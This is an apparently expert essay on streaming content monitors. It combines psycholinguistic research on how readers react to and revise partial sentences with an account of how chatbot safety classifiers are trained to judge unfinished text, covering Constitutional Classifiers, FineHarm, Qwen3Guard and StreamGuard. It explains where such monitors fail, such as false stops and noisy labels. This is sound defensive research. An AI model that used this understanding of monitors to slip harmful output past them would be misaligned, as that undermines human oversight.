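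The two sides now disagree less about the data than about how to interpret a very small effect. The effect should be small, because "an" doesn't rule out a kite. The boy might fly "an old kite". The outcome of this dispute matters less than it might seem for forecasting harm, because a forecaster only has to know what sort of thing is coming, not the next word. Listeners who look at the cake when they hear "eat" are making a similar kind of prediction.

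### Reactions to objectionable statements

The closest human parallel to early harm detection is a Dutch experiment on people's values. For *Right or Wrong?* (2009), Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues recruited 21 members of a strict Christian party and 22 non-religious men who voted for parties with opposite views. All the participants were men because the Christian party admitted only men at the time. They read statements one word at a time and then marked how much they agreed. Some read "Watching TV to relax is wrong in my opinion", while others read the same statement with "fine" in place of "wrong". The researchers had tested 158 such statements on 300 other men and kept 90 on which the two groups clearly disagreed.

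The brain signal became more positive 200 to 250 milliseconds after the appearance of a word that clashed with the reader's values. A small N400 followed at about 400 milliseconds, then a second positive shift between 500 and 650 milliseconds, a kind that researchers associate with extra attention to emotionally important things. The key word stayed on the screen for about 550 milliseconds on average and was followed by a 150-millisecond blank, so the whole reaction was over before the next word appeared.

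Both groups showed this pattern, but on opposite statements, so it can't have come from the word "wrong" alone. Van Berkum and colleagues also tested sentences that put the same evaluative words before the issue, as in "I think it is acceptable that people...". Those words didn't yet clash with anything, and they found no difference.

This is strong evidence that people can begin to disapprove in the middle of a sentence, but it is far from showing that the early reaction predicts the reader's verdict. The differences were about half a microvolt, averaged over many trials and people. A shift that small is very hard to see in a single trial, because the researchers excluded only trials in which the signal went beyond 75 microvolts or drifted by at least 40, so much larger fluctuations could remain. The analysis also covered only the two-thirds of trials on which the reader went on to agree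 or disagree strongly, in line with his group. It therefore shows that strong disagreement tends to come with an early reaction. Monitoring would require knowing how often an early reaction ends in disagreement, which can't be calculated from trials selected by their outcome.

The statements were also easy cases, because Van Berkum and colleagues wrote them so that the key word made the message clear and the words after it only finished the sentence. They didn't test what happens when "Watching TV to relax is wrong" continues with "according to my grandmother".

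### The word or the speaker's meaning?

Readers who react early to an insult may be reacting to what the speaker is doing, or only to an ugly word. Struiksma, De Mulder and Van Berkum (2022), in *Do People Get Used to Insulting Language?*, tried to distinguish the two with 79 female students. Each student read 180 insults ("Linda is horrible"), 180 compliments ("Linda is an angel") and 180 neutral statements ("Linda is Dutch"). Half the sentences of each type used her own name and half used another woman's.

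Insults produced a response 0.76 microvolts more positive than compliments did between 200 and 250 milliseconds after the last word. This gap did not detectably depend on whose name was in the sentence. It was also just as large at the end of the session, after each insult had appeared nine times, whereas a difference later in the response had faded away. Struiksma and colleagues conclude that the early response comes from the word itself. People have come across "horrible" in unpleasant situations all their lives, and the brain retrieves that association along with the meaning, as a "quick-and-dirty" guess at what the word will turn out to mean here.

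I find this explanation (or rather, the part of it that concerns the word) convincing as far as it goes.

But the speakers were three fictional men whose opinions didn't affect the readers' lives, so readers had hardly any speaker's meaning to react to. The experiment shows that a word can set off the early response by itself, but it doesn't rule out that the speaker's intentions sometimes matter that early too.

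Meng and colleagues instead kept the words harmless. Their readers saw "So she sped up the car immediately" after one of three introductions: Rose was late for work, children were crossing the road in front of her, or her car had no gas. Only the introduction could make "sped up" objectionable, and this time the researchers found no difference between the versions from 150 to 250 milliseconds. From about 300 milliseconds, the version with the children produced a more positive signal than the version with no gas. Ratings of how moral each passage was explained the later part of this response better than ratings of how plausible it was. But the readers' own ratings of the objectionable passages didn't reliably predict the size of their responses. With 33 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

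In the Dutch survey, even the early response depended on the combination of word, issue and reader, so the first 250 milliseconds don't always reflect the word alone. Meng and colleagues point out that words such as "wrong" and "bad" carry strong connotations even in isolation, and that the Dutch participants had to evaluate every statement. The connotations can't be the whole explanation, because "wrong" has much the same ones for both groups. The task may matter more. A man who has just read "Watching TV to relax is" and knows that he must give an opinion may already have one ready, and then a single word is enough to contradict it. Van Berkum and colleagues had not expected the early response and explained it only tentatively.

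Experiments on swearing also suggest that context has some early influence. Sung (2025), in *Swearing or Non-Swearing?*, found a larger early response to a swear word that came before its context than to one that came after it. Later, between 550 and 750 milliseconds, swear words drew a stronger response after a pleasant context than after an unpleasant one. Readers may also delay part of their interpretation. Donahoo, Pfeifer and Lai (2022), in *Cursed Concepts*, used sentences such as "The damn dog peed on the couch", where "damn" might express annoyance at the dog or at the whole situation. At the swear word, the late response was no different from the response to an ordinary adjective such as "black". They infer that readers wait to find out what the speaker is annoyed at.

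A classifier can do what these readers do, and it can use the context sooner. The readers react to a word first and work out the context 100 milliseconds later, whereas a classifier can take in the whole prefix at every token. Like the readers, it doesn't have the rest of the text. A reader who objects to "is a thief and a liar" in the sentence about the neighbour can reconsider on reaching "wrote the man whom a court fined", but a monitor with a latched verdict can't change it.

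## What happens when later words overturn an earlier reading?

When later words rule out a reader's first interpretation, the reader usually notices and tries to revise it. Revising takes time, and part of the first interpretation often survives. Most of the evidence comes from garden-path sentences, where the grammar alone rules out the first interpretation, so keeping any part of it is clearly a mistake.

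### A garden path, word by word

Take the sentence "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed".

| Words so far | What a reader probably understands |
|---|---|
| While Anna dressed | Anna was putting clothes on somebody, perhaps herself |
| While Anna dressed the baby | Anna was putting clothes on the baby |
| While Anna dressed the baby spit up | The baby spit up while Anna was putting on her own clothes |

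The reader runs into trouble at "spit", which needs a subject. The only candidate is "the baby", which the reader has already taken as the object of "dressed". Making "the baby" the subject of "spit up" fixes the second half of the sentence, but the reader must then reinterpret the first half too. Without an object, "dressed" means that Anna was dressing herself. A comma after "dressed" would have prevented the misreading.

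*Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues, 2001) describes two explanations of the initial mistake. In the garden-path model (Frazier and Rayner, 1982), readers build a single analysis and attach each new phrase to the clause they are already reading if the grammar allows it, so they put "the baby" in Anna's clause. When that analysis fails, they have to go back and build another, which psychologists call *reanalysis*. Eye tracking shows signs of this, as readers look at "spit" for a long time and often jump back to reread.

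In parallel accounts, such as the surprisal theory of Hale and Levy, readers keep several analyses of a sentence in mind and rank them using clues such as how often a verb takes an object and whether there is a comma. Suppose that after "the baby" in "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", a reader gives a 95% probability to Anna dressing the baby and 5% to the baby starting a new clause. At "spit", the 5% rises to 100%, and the reader doesn't have to build a new analysis. If "spit" can occur only in the less likely analysis, its probability is at most 5% and its surprisal is at least 4.3 bits. Under surprisal theory, this surprisal should account for all of the difficulty.

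In compromise accounts, readers keep a few analyses and drop the rest. If they dropped the one that turns out to be right, they have to reconstruct it from memory, much as in the serial account.

A brain response called the *P600* may be part of this repair. It is a positive wave in brain recordings that starts about 500 milliseconds after a grammatical error or a word that doesn't fit the structure so far, and often peaks at around 600 milliseconds. It appears in both listeners and readers. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, discuss an earlier experiment that recorded brain activity and eye movements together. When a sentence ended in a word that made no sense, readers showed an N400 whether or not they looked back. They also showed a large P600, but only when they looked back. Some researchers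 think the P600 reflects the brain detecting an error, and others think it reflects difficulty fitting the word into the sentence. Under either interpretation, a P600 doesn't show that the repair succeeded.

### Did Anna dress the baby?

Christianson and colleagues tested a common, long-standing assumption among psychologists that readers either recover completely from a garden path or fail to understand the sentence. In one experiment, 36 students read sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" at their own pace and then answered questions such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The sentence doesn't say that he did, but 29% of answers were "yes". When the sentence included a different object for "hunted" ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"), the figure was 11%.

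The students might have sensibly guessed that a man hunting near a deer was hunting the deer. Christianson and colleagues therefore used verbs such as "dress", "bathe" and "shave", which rule out that kind of guess. If a sentence says that Anna dressed but doesn't say whom, it means she dressed herself.

Sixteen students read sentences like the one about Anna, but with "that was small and cute" added after "the baby". These were mixed with sentences that had the clauses in the opposite order, beginning with the baby and ending with "while Anna dressed". Another 16 students read sentences in the garden-path order, some with a comma after "dressed" and some without. The table gives the share of wrong answers to questions such as "Did Anna dress the baby?"

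| Comparison | Garden path | Version without a garden path |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses in the opposite order | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| Comma after "dressed" | 57.3% | 11.5% |

Every version was followed by the same question, and only about one answer in eight was wrong without the garden path, so the errors did not come only from the question suggesting the wrong reading. The students were not merely guessing either. In the first comparison, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 4 was 3.38 when they were wrong about a garden path and 3.30 when they were right.

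Readers had noticed that something was wrong, though. In another experiment, 24 students read about Harry, who was chewing when a steak fell to the floor. When asked whether the steak fell, they answered correctly about 90% of the time, so they had understood that the steak was the subject of "fell", but they still hadn't dropped their earlier reading that Harry was chewing it.

The participants were small groups of students at one university, and the added description of the baby makes recovery harder. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) had found that recovery depends on the distance between the main noun of the misread phrase and the word that exposes the mistake. The steak sentences show the same effect. Readers wrongly answered that Harry chewed the steak 51% of the time after "As Harry chewed the brown and juicy steak fell to the floor", and 73% of the time after "As Harry chewed the steak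 that was brown and juicy fell to the floor". In the second version, readers reach "steak" earlier and have longer to settle into the wrong reading.

### A faulty parse or a leftover memory?

Readers might believe that Anna dressed the baby because they never worked out the correct grammar of the sentence, or because they worked it out but still remember their first reading.

In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) tested whether readers had worked out a sentence's grammar without asking them about it. They tracked the eyes of 24 students as they read. One sentence began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself" and ended with a deadline for a reply. The word "himself" is jarring only to a reader who has understood that David's mother is the one who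 grew worried. Readers slowed down at "himself", compared with a version about David's father, even when the sentence had first misled them, so they must have built the correct structure by then. In a second experiment, the initial misreading of one sentence still interfered with reading the next. Slattery and colleagues concluded that readers build the right structure but don't clear away the old one.

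Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *Lingering misinterpretation of garden-path sentences and structural representation*, pointed out a gap in this argument. Slattery and colleagues never asked their readers what the sentences meant, so the slowdown at "himself" might have come entirely from the times when readers had understood correctly. Huang and Ferreira ran the test again with 120 people in an eye-tracking study and 144 in a self-paced reading study, and asked a question after every test sentence. Only 48% and 46% of the answers about garden-path sentences were right, respectively. But readers who answered incorrectly slowed down at a mismatched "himself" about as much as those who answered correctly. This favours memory over grammar as the source of the error, though the absence of a difference is weaker evidence than a difference would be.

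*Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* gives a reason why this might happen. If people interpret a sentence as they read it, they have already formed the thought that Anna dressed the baby by the time they reach "spit", and correcting how they read the grammar doesn't delete that thought.

### Good enough for what?

Fernanda Ferreira, a psychologist who took part in most of these studies, and her colleagues regard such errors as normal. In their theory of *good-enough processing*, people analyse a sentence only as thoroughly as their purpose requires. *Good enough processing*, a review of twenty years of this work, explains that detailed analysis uses a lot of mental resources and is often unnecessary.

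People also misread sentences that aren't garden paths. After reading "The dog was bitten by the man", they often think the dog did the biting. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. Christianson and colleagues also mention an old finding that people who paraphrase "Don't print that or I won't sue you" tend to turn it into "If you print that, I'll sue you". They replace the original, which makes little sense, with the threat they expected.

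Other theorists had given grammar a larger role. Frazier and Clifton held that, apart from outright errors, readers don't violate the rules of grammar when working out what a sentence means. MacDonald, Pearlmutter and Seidenberg accepted that a partial analysis is sometimes enough for a listener, but called such cases "degenerate". The experiments with "himself" partly support these critics, because readers do seem to arrive at a grammatical structure in the end. The results suggest that readers then don't fully discard their earlier reading.

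The idea that effort depends on the task is also a problem for the theory. In a later study with 2,000 readers, every sentence came with a question, so readers had a reason to read carefully. Accuracy was 37.2% on the questions that tested whether they had sorted out sentences like the one about Bill and the deer. Some of those errors were surely reasonable guesses, since the verbs allowed them. Still, it is hard to say in advance how much analysis would have been "enough" for these readers, which makes the theory difficult to refute.

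Early impressions can also distort the labels researchers use to score a monitor. Each label is supposed to reflect the whole text, but an annotator who reads quickly may mark a text as a threat because of an early impression that the last clause should have corrected. Researchers would then count a monitor as wrong for correctly taking that clause into account.

### Why language models underestimate the difficulty

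If reanalysis were only a shift of belief between analyses, a language model's probabilities should be enough to predict how long it takes. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,000 readers in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. They wrote sets of garden-path sentences that continue with the same words.

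- The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm. (Somebody fed the girl lamb.)
- When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm.
- The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm.

In each sentence, "remained" shows that the obvious reading is wrong. In a self-paced reading test, people read these sentences and unambiguous versions, such as "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Compared with the unambiguous versions, the garden-path sentences slowed readers most at the word after "remained", by 202 milliseconds for the first type of sentence, 150 for the second and 64 for the third.

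To predict the delays, Huang and colleagues first used ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds. With GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, each bit added about 1.1 milliseconds on the word itself and another 1.1 on the next word. They then applied these rates to the garden-path sentences. For the first type, GPT-2 and an older kind of model both predicted a delay of about 7 milliseconds, roughly a thirtieth of the real one. Both models also predicted much the same delay for all three types, although the types differ greatly in how much they slow people down.

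At 1.1 milliseconds per bit, surprise could account for a delay of 202 milliseconds at the next word only if "remained" carried about 180 bits of surprisal, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in $2^{180}$. No language model assigns "remained" a probability anywhere near that low.

Key presses can't distinguish reading more slowly from stopping to think again. Timkey and colleagues therefore tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read the same sentences and let them go back to earlier words. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values from many models. The table gives the average effect of a garden path at the word that reveals it.

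| | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reading time when the eyes then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes went back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time, including rereading, when the eyes went back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicts reading time well when reading goes smoothly, but not when readers go back to earlier words. Timkey and colleagues compared words in the same range of GPT-2 surprisal, 12 to 15 bits. Readers who turned back at the next word took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past it in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. No single rate of milliseconds per bit can produce both averages.

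In these tests, models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects and so matched human reading times less well. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, separated surprise at the grammatical structure from surprise at the particular word. According to Huang and colleagues, giving the structure more weight brought the predictions a little closer to human reading times, but they remained far too small. However, *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from a suitable model can account for these effects. The models a developer would usually have available still clearly underestimate them.

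This limits what model probabilities can be used for. Suppose a developer wants to know how readers will take a post that opens with an accusation and withdraws it in the last line. If a language model gives the last line a fairly high probability, that doesn't mean readers will easily revise their first impression. Even a perfect prediction of their reading time wouldn't show whether they understood the post correctly. In Huang and Ferreira's experiments, longer reading at the point of repair was associated with more wrong answers.

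The shortfall does not count in the same way against forecasting the final judgement, because a forecaster needs to know how likely each ending is, not how hard people will find it. The evidence on likelihood is fairly encouraging. The models' surprisal matched human reading quite well when no later word overturned the earlier reading, which suggests that their next-word predictions are fairly close to people's.

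### Retractions in longer texts

Readers of a longer text build a picture of what happened, who was involved and what caused what. Psychologists call this a *situation model*. A correction requires the reader to change the model, sometimes long after forming it, but no grammatical error forces the reader to do so.

The standard experiment uses a news story about a warehouse fire. As *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes it, people read 10 to 15 short statements one after another. An early statement implies that somebody carelessly stored flammable materials there, and a later one corrects this. The readers then answer questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions. Many still bring up the flammable materials, even when they remember the correction. Warning people beforehand that misinformation tends to persist doesn't eliminate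 this *continued influence effect*.

To measure the effect, researchers need two comparison groups, one that reads the false statement without a correction and one that never reads it. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, corrected readers usually rely on the false statement less than the first group but often more than the second, so a correction often removes only part of the statement's influence.

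Estimates of how much a retraction helps vary. *Vaccination against misinformation* reports that retractions reduce reliance on misinformation only slightly, sometimes not at all, and in a few disputed cases even increase it. The type of story may matter. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes an experiment in which people read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals in the water. The story then reported that there was no evidence against the company and that it had complied with all standards, but readers still tended to agree that the company should take responsibility. They may have held on to the original explanation partly because the story offered no other explanation for the dead fish in the water.

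The results are less clear for opinions about a person, which are closer to the insults and accusations that a monitor has to judge. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which readers learned something bad about somebody and then read a retraction. While it stood, the information greatly lowered their opinion of the person. One experiment found a small lasting effect after the retraction, the other two found none, and an analysis of all three together was inconclusive.

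A post might blame a neighbour for stealing a bicycle, then end by admitting that he was abroad that week. A competent judge would probably call the finished post harmless, since it clears him. The experiments on people's reputations are some reason to hope that readers will think no worse of him. The experiments on causes are less reassuring, because the post names no other suspect and so leaves the theft unexplained. Neither kind of experiment tested a post like this one, or one whose last line reveals that the accusation was a quotation or a joke, so that the writer never made the claim.

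Even so, the accusation may do harm that the final judgement leaves out, because readers may still believe it after later words change the verdict on the text. In the stopping rule described earlier, $d_t$ is the harm from letting one more token appear. It seemed small for an insult that the writer may soon disown, but it is probably larger for a false accusation that explains something readers care about, even if the writer takes it back. The same applies when a service shows an answer and then withdraws it, because removing the words from the screen doesn't make readers forget them.

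## How are classifiers trained to judge unfinished text?

To train a classifier, developers show it many texts with the correct answers and adjust its internal numbers until its answers come close to the correct ones. Most safety datasets give each complete response a single label, harmful or harmless. A streaming monitor scores the text after every token, so its developers need a correct answer, or *target*, for every prefix, and must construct these targets from the single label.

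Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a nasty birthday message to a colleague, and it replies, "Happy birthday, Tom. You ruin every party, you pig." A service that bans abuse would judge the finished reply harmful. The table shows the targets four methods would produce for this reply, where 1 means harmful, 0 means harmless, and each word counts as one token. The figures in the last column are made up for illustration.

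| Newest word | Copy the final label | Mark content words in harmful sentences | Mark everything from the first unsafe token | Average 16 possible endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| birthday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| You | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| ruin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| every | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| party | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| you | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
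| pig | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Copying the final label

The simplest method gives every prefix the label of the finished text. Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* this way. They took a language model and added a *value head*, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a score between 0 and 1. For a response of $T$ tokens with final label $y$, training reduces the loss

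$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,\, p_{T'})$$

where $p_{T'}$ is the score after $T'$ tokens. The second term is binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln p$ for a harmful text and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so a confident wrong score costs a lot. The first term penalises the model for predicting the next token badly, which helps to prevent overfitting.

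With enough data, copied labels produce a forecaster, because training averages over many texts. If ten messages in the training data begin with "Happy birthday, Tom" and four of them are harmful, that prefix gets four targets of 1 and six of 0, and the loss is lowest at a score of 0.4. This is the ideal prefix score $V_t$ for the training data. The averaging weakens Kavumba and colleagues' objection that even "Happy" gets a target of 1 when it begins a harmful message. However, hardly any long prefix occurs twice, so the classifier sees one ending for each and has to generalise from similar texts.

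Copying also assumes that future texts will continue from a given opening the way the training texts did. A model without harmlessness training wrote many of the training texts by answering questions it had also written, based on a list of permitted and forbidden topics. A chatbot with safety training would surely continue many of the same openings less harmfully. Sharma and colleagues chose their threshold by testing different values on other conversations, so it matters little for them whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm.

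Sharma and colleagues also changed the score during training. At first, $p_{T'}$ is the value head's output at token $T'$. Over the first three-quarters of training, they gradually replace it with the highest output so far, which better matches a system that cannot undo a stop. This change also penalizes a false peak much more heavily. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives the second word of a harmless nine-word message a score of 0.9. With the original score, that mistake adds $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$ to the loss once. With the highest score so far, it adds 2.3 at each of the eight words from the second to the last, or 18.4 in all. They found that the change improved performance, but that using the highest score from the start could make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token then receives any correction.

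They also tried a design in which the model reads the text inside a written instruction that asks whether it is harmful, and answers with a word. This was more accurate than the value head for both requests and responses, especially requests. They suggest that answering in words is closer to what a language model has already learned to do, and that a new layer overfits more easily. They still chose the value head for responses because it made streaming simpler to implement. The value head produces a score at each token as the model reads, whereas a classifier that answers a question would presumably have to answer it again for every prefix.

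### Marking the harmful words

Li and colleagues wanted training targets that identify the harmful part of a response. To build their dataset, FineHarm, they had a language model split each response into sentences and label every sentence. In the harmful sentences, they marked nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words such as "the" and "of" as harmless. In the birthday message, this method marks "ruin", "party" and "pig" as harmful.

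The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, criticises FineHarm for odd labels like the one that marks "party" as harmful. The team checked the labels by hand and found a lot of noise. They argue that harm usually comes from a combination of words, so a single token often has no stable label of its own. Li and colleagues had tried two alternatives to the grammatical rule. One marked words that were much more likely under a model without safety training than under one with it, and the other had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless. The grammatical rule is crude, but classifiers trained on its labels did best, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and for harmless responses) of 97.9, against 89.9 for the first alternative and 92.8 for the second.

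A more serious problem for early prediction is that Li and colleagues dropped every harmless response that contained a sentence labelled harmful. They collected 29,564 harmless responses and kept 16,245. If this filter accounts for the whole difference, it removed 45% of the harmless responses, compared with 9% of the harmful ones. It would probably have removed a response that quotes an insult in one sentence and condemns it in the next. In the remaining data, every response with a harmful sentence is labelled harmful, so a monitor trained on FineHarm doesn't learn that a response can contain such a sentence and still be harmless overall. The test set is a tenth of the same data, so it doesn't measure this failure.

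Their classifier, the *Streaming Content Monitor* (SCM), has one part that scores each token and another that scores the complete response. The loss combines three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\ln(1 - c_{\text{response}} + c_{\text{response}} \cdot c_{\text{token}})$$

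Here $c_{\text{response}}$ is the score for the whole response and $c_{\text{token}}$ is the highest score of any token in it. The last term enforces the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token. If the response scores 0.9 and its highest token score is 0.2, the term is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9, the term falls to 0.09. The term barely penalizes the reverse mismatch, equaling only 0.01 when the response scores 0.1 and its highest token score is 0.9, so the monitor has to learn from the token labels alone not to flag harmless responses. After training, Li and colleagues remove the part of the monitor that scores whole responses.

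Li and colleagues compared SCM with ordinary classifiers built on the same Qwen2.5 models and trained on complete responses. They tested these classifiers on both complete responses and successively longer prefixes. The table gives macro F1.

| Size of model | Ordinary classifier, complete responses | Ordinary classifier, prefixes | SCM, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
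| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The ordinary classifiers failed on prefixes by stopping too many harmless responses. The largest caught 98.4% of harmful responses but also stopped 36.8% of the harmless ones, even though it had to flag ten tokens before a response counted as harmful. It had been trained only on finished texts and was now judging hundreds of fragments, any of which could contribute to a false stop. The largest SCM stopped only 2.3% of harmless responses, and it stopped the harmful ones after reading 18% of their tokens on average.

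SCM beats the classifier with the complete text at the 7-billion size, but this is weak evidence in its favor. The ordinary classifier of that size did worse than one a fifth as large, which suggests that its training went badly. At the two smaller sizes SCM did slightly worse than the ordinary classifier, as expected given that it had less text to judge. Comparing the last two columns is more informative, and the gain there is large at every size.

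### Finding the first unsafe token

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two kinds of guard classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen for complete texts and Qwen3Guard-Stream for text in progress. The training data for Qwen3Guard-Stream had labels only for whole responses, so the team constructed the missing labels in two steps, looking for the exact point at which a response becomes harmful.

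First, several language models continue the response from each prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judges the $k$ completed versions. A prefix passes this step if

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\text{version } j \text{ is unsafe or controversial}] \ge 0.85$$

The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in a pilot experiment. "Controversial" is a middle category for texts that some services would allow and others wouldn't. Second, a much larger model is told to read only the prefix, without guessing what comes next, and decide whether it is already unsafe. The first token that passes both steps is the boundary. Tokens before it are labeled safe, and the rest, including the boundary token, get the label of the whole response.

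With 16 rollouts, at least 14 have to turn out harmful. The birthday message reaches that number at "ruin", but the judge is given only "Happy birthday, Tom. You ruin", which isn't an insult yet. The boundary therefore comes two words later, at "party". Without the judge, the method would put the boundary at "ruin" because of text the models wrote after it. The team added the judge after noticing that language models sometimes continue an innocent prefix with harmful text.

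The rollouts can only move the boundary later in the text. If the models usually soften an insult in the next clause, fewer than 85% of the completed versions will be harmful, and the prefix will stay "safe" even if the judge rates it harmful. The target therefore depends on how those models tend to continue text, though less than a pure forecast would.

The target for an unfinished message also depends on its real ending. If the message had continued "you pig, and we wouldn't have it any other way", and the annotators had taken this as affection, the finished text would be safe and have no boundary. "You ruin every party" would then get a target of 0 instead of the 1 it got in the first message. A classifier trained on both messages will give it a score somewhere between the two. Training on boundary labels therefore teaches a classifier to partly predict how the text will end, even though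 the labels are meant to describe only the text so far.

To test the monitor's timing, the team had annotators mark the earliest unsafe sentence in each response. They marked sentences because people often disagree about the exact token where harm begins, and the team discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed. In nearly 86% of the remaining 813 responses, the first token the monitor flagged was in the marked sentence. Responses that included the chatbot's preliminary reasoning were harder, because such reasoning is long and loosely organised. In a set of 569 such responses, the monitor detected the harm within the first 128 tokens about two-thirds of the time.

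### Averaging possible endings

Kavumba and colleagues also use rollouts, but they keep the average as the target instead of turning it into a yes or no. Their monitor, StreamGuard, learns to predict

$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde{y}^{(m)})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{\le t}$ is the response so far, $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th sampled continuation, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the judge's score for the two joined together. They take four continuations from each of four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, which makes 16 per prefix. Qwen3Guard does the judging. Only the last token gets the actual label of the response.

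This target doesn't depend on how the training text happened to end. "You ruin every party" gets 0.94 whether the next words are cruel or affectionate, because both messages have the same possible futures at that point. It is also less noisy. A copied label amounts to a single rollout, and if the true chance of harm is 50%, it will always miss by 0.5 in one direction or the other. The average of 16 independent rollouts typically misses by about 0.125. (Rollouts from the same model resemble each other, so the real error is probably somewhat larger.)

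This method takes a lot of computation, since a response of 200 tokens would need 3,200 continuations, each with its own verdict. Kavumba and colleagues found that they could skip most of these. Generating continuations at each of the first 64 tokens and at every fourth token after that gave an average F1 of 82.0 on tests of responses. Using only every eighth token almost from the start gave 81.9. They also generate continuations only for harmful requests, because only those led to harmful responses in their training data.

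The choice of model to write the continuations matters more. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of the 813 harmful responses by the end of the marked sentence when Llama 3 8B alone wrote the continuations, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. The test responses were the same, so the difference comes from how each model tends to continue a text. If a model often backs out of harmful answers, early prefixes get low targets and the monitor learns to flag responses later. The mixture of four models produced 92.6%, with a better F1 than either model alone on the ordinary tests. The mixture is a sensible compromise, but the right model is the chatbot that the monitor will watch, because no mixture of other models can be relied on to behave like it.

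Developers can change the balance between missed harm and false alarms by training the classifier to predict the worst or best continuation's score instead of the average. When trained on the worst score, StreamGuard stops 95.1% of harmful responses in time but wrongly flags 6.8% of the harmless responses in XSTest, which were chosen because they share vocabulary with harmful requests. It flags 4.5% when trained on the average. When trained on the best score, it flags 4.1% but stops only 82.5% in time. Neither the worst nor the best score predicts how harmful the finished text is likely to be. The worst of 16 continuations will look bad for many harmless openings because there are so many chances for one to go wrong.

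### Weighting the loss

Rollouts take a lot of compute, but developers can train a classifier without them. They can copy the final label to every token, as Sharma and colleagues first did, and then give some tokens more weight in training. In a harmful response, the tokens that already look harmful get most of the weight, so training barely pushes the scores for the innocent opening towards 1.

In the 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use such a weighting to train *probes*, small classifiers that read the chatbot's own internal states and so cost almost nothing to run. They also average the probe's raw score $z$ over the last $M$ tokens during training:

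$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose $M$ is 4 and the raw scores are −4, −4, −4 and 8. The last score alone corresponds to a probability of 99.97%. The average is −1, which corresponds to 27%, so averaging keeps one strange token from getting the whole response flagged. The paper's experiments showed that the smoothing and the weighting were both crucial to the probes' performance.

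The weights come from the probe's own scores, which at the start of training are close to random. The *SingProbe Technical Report* points out that a token with an accidentally high score then gets a large weight, and the error feeds on itself. SingProbe therefore uses the weights

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/\kappa}}{\sum_s e^{\beta p_s/\kappa}}$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted probability at token $t$ and $\kappa$ is a constant that sets how sharply the weights differ. The factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the spread of the predictions. While the probe gives every token much the same score, $\beta$ is near 0 and all tokens count equally.

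Suppose that later in training the probe gives the nine words of the birthday message scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. With $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, the first three words get a weight of about 0.5% each and the last three about 28% each. In a harmless message of the same length, all the words score about the same, so each gets a weight of about 11%.

This changes what the score means. If "Happy birthday, Tom" opens equally many harmful and harmless messages, a forecaster should give it 0.5. But at those weights the harmless messages pull about twenty times as hard on the opening, and the loss is lowest at

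$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 11.1} \approx 0.04$$

With the weighting, copied labels train something close to a boundary detector instead of a forecaster, and nobody has to mark the boundaries. That may be what a developer wants, but the score is no longer the chance that the text will end badly, so the guarantees for calibrated forecasts don't apply to it.

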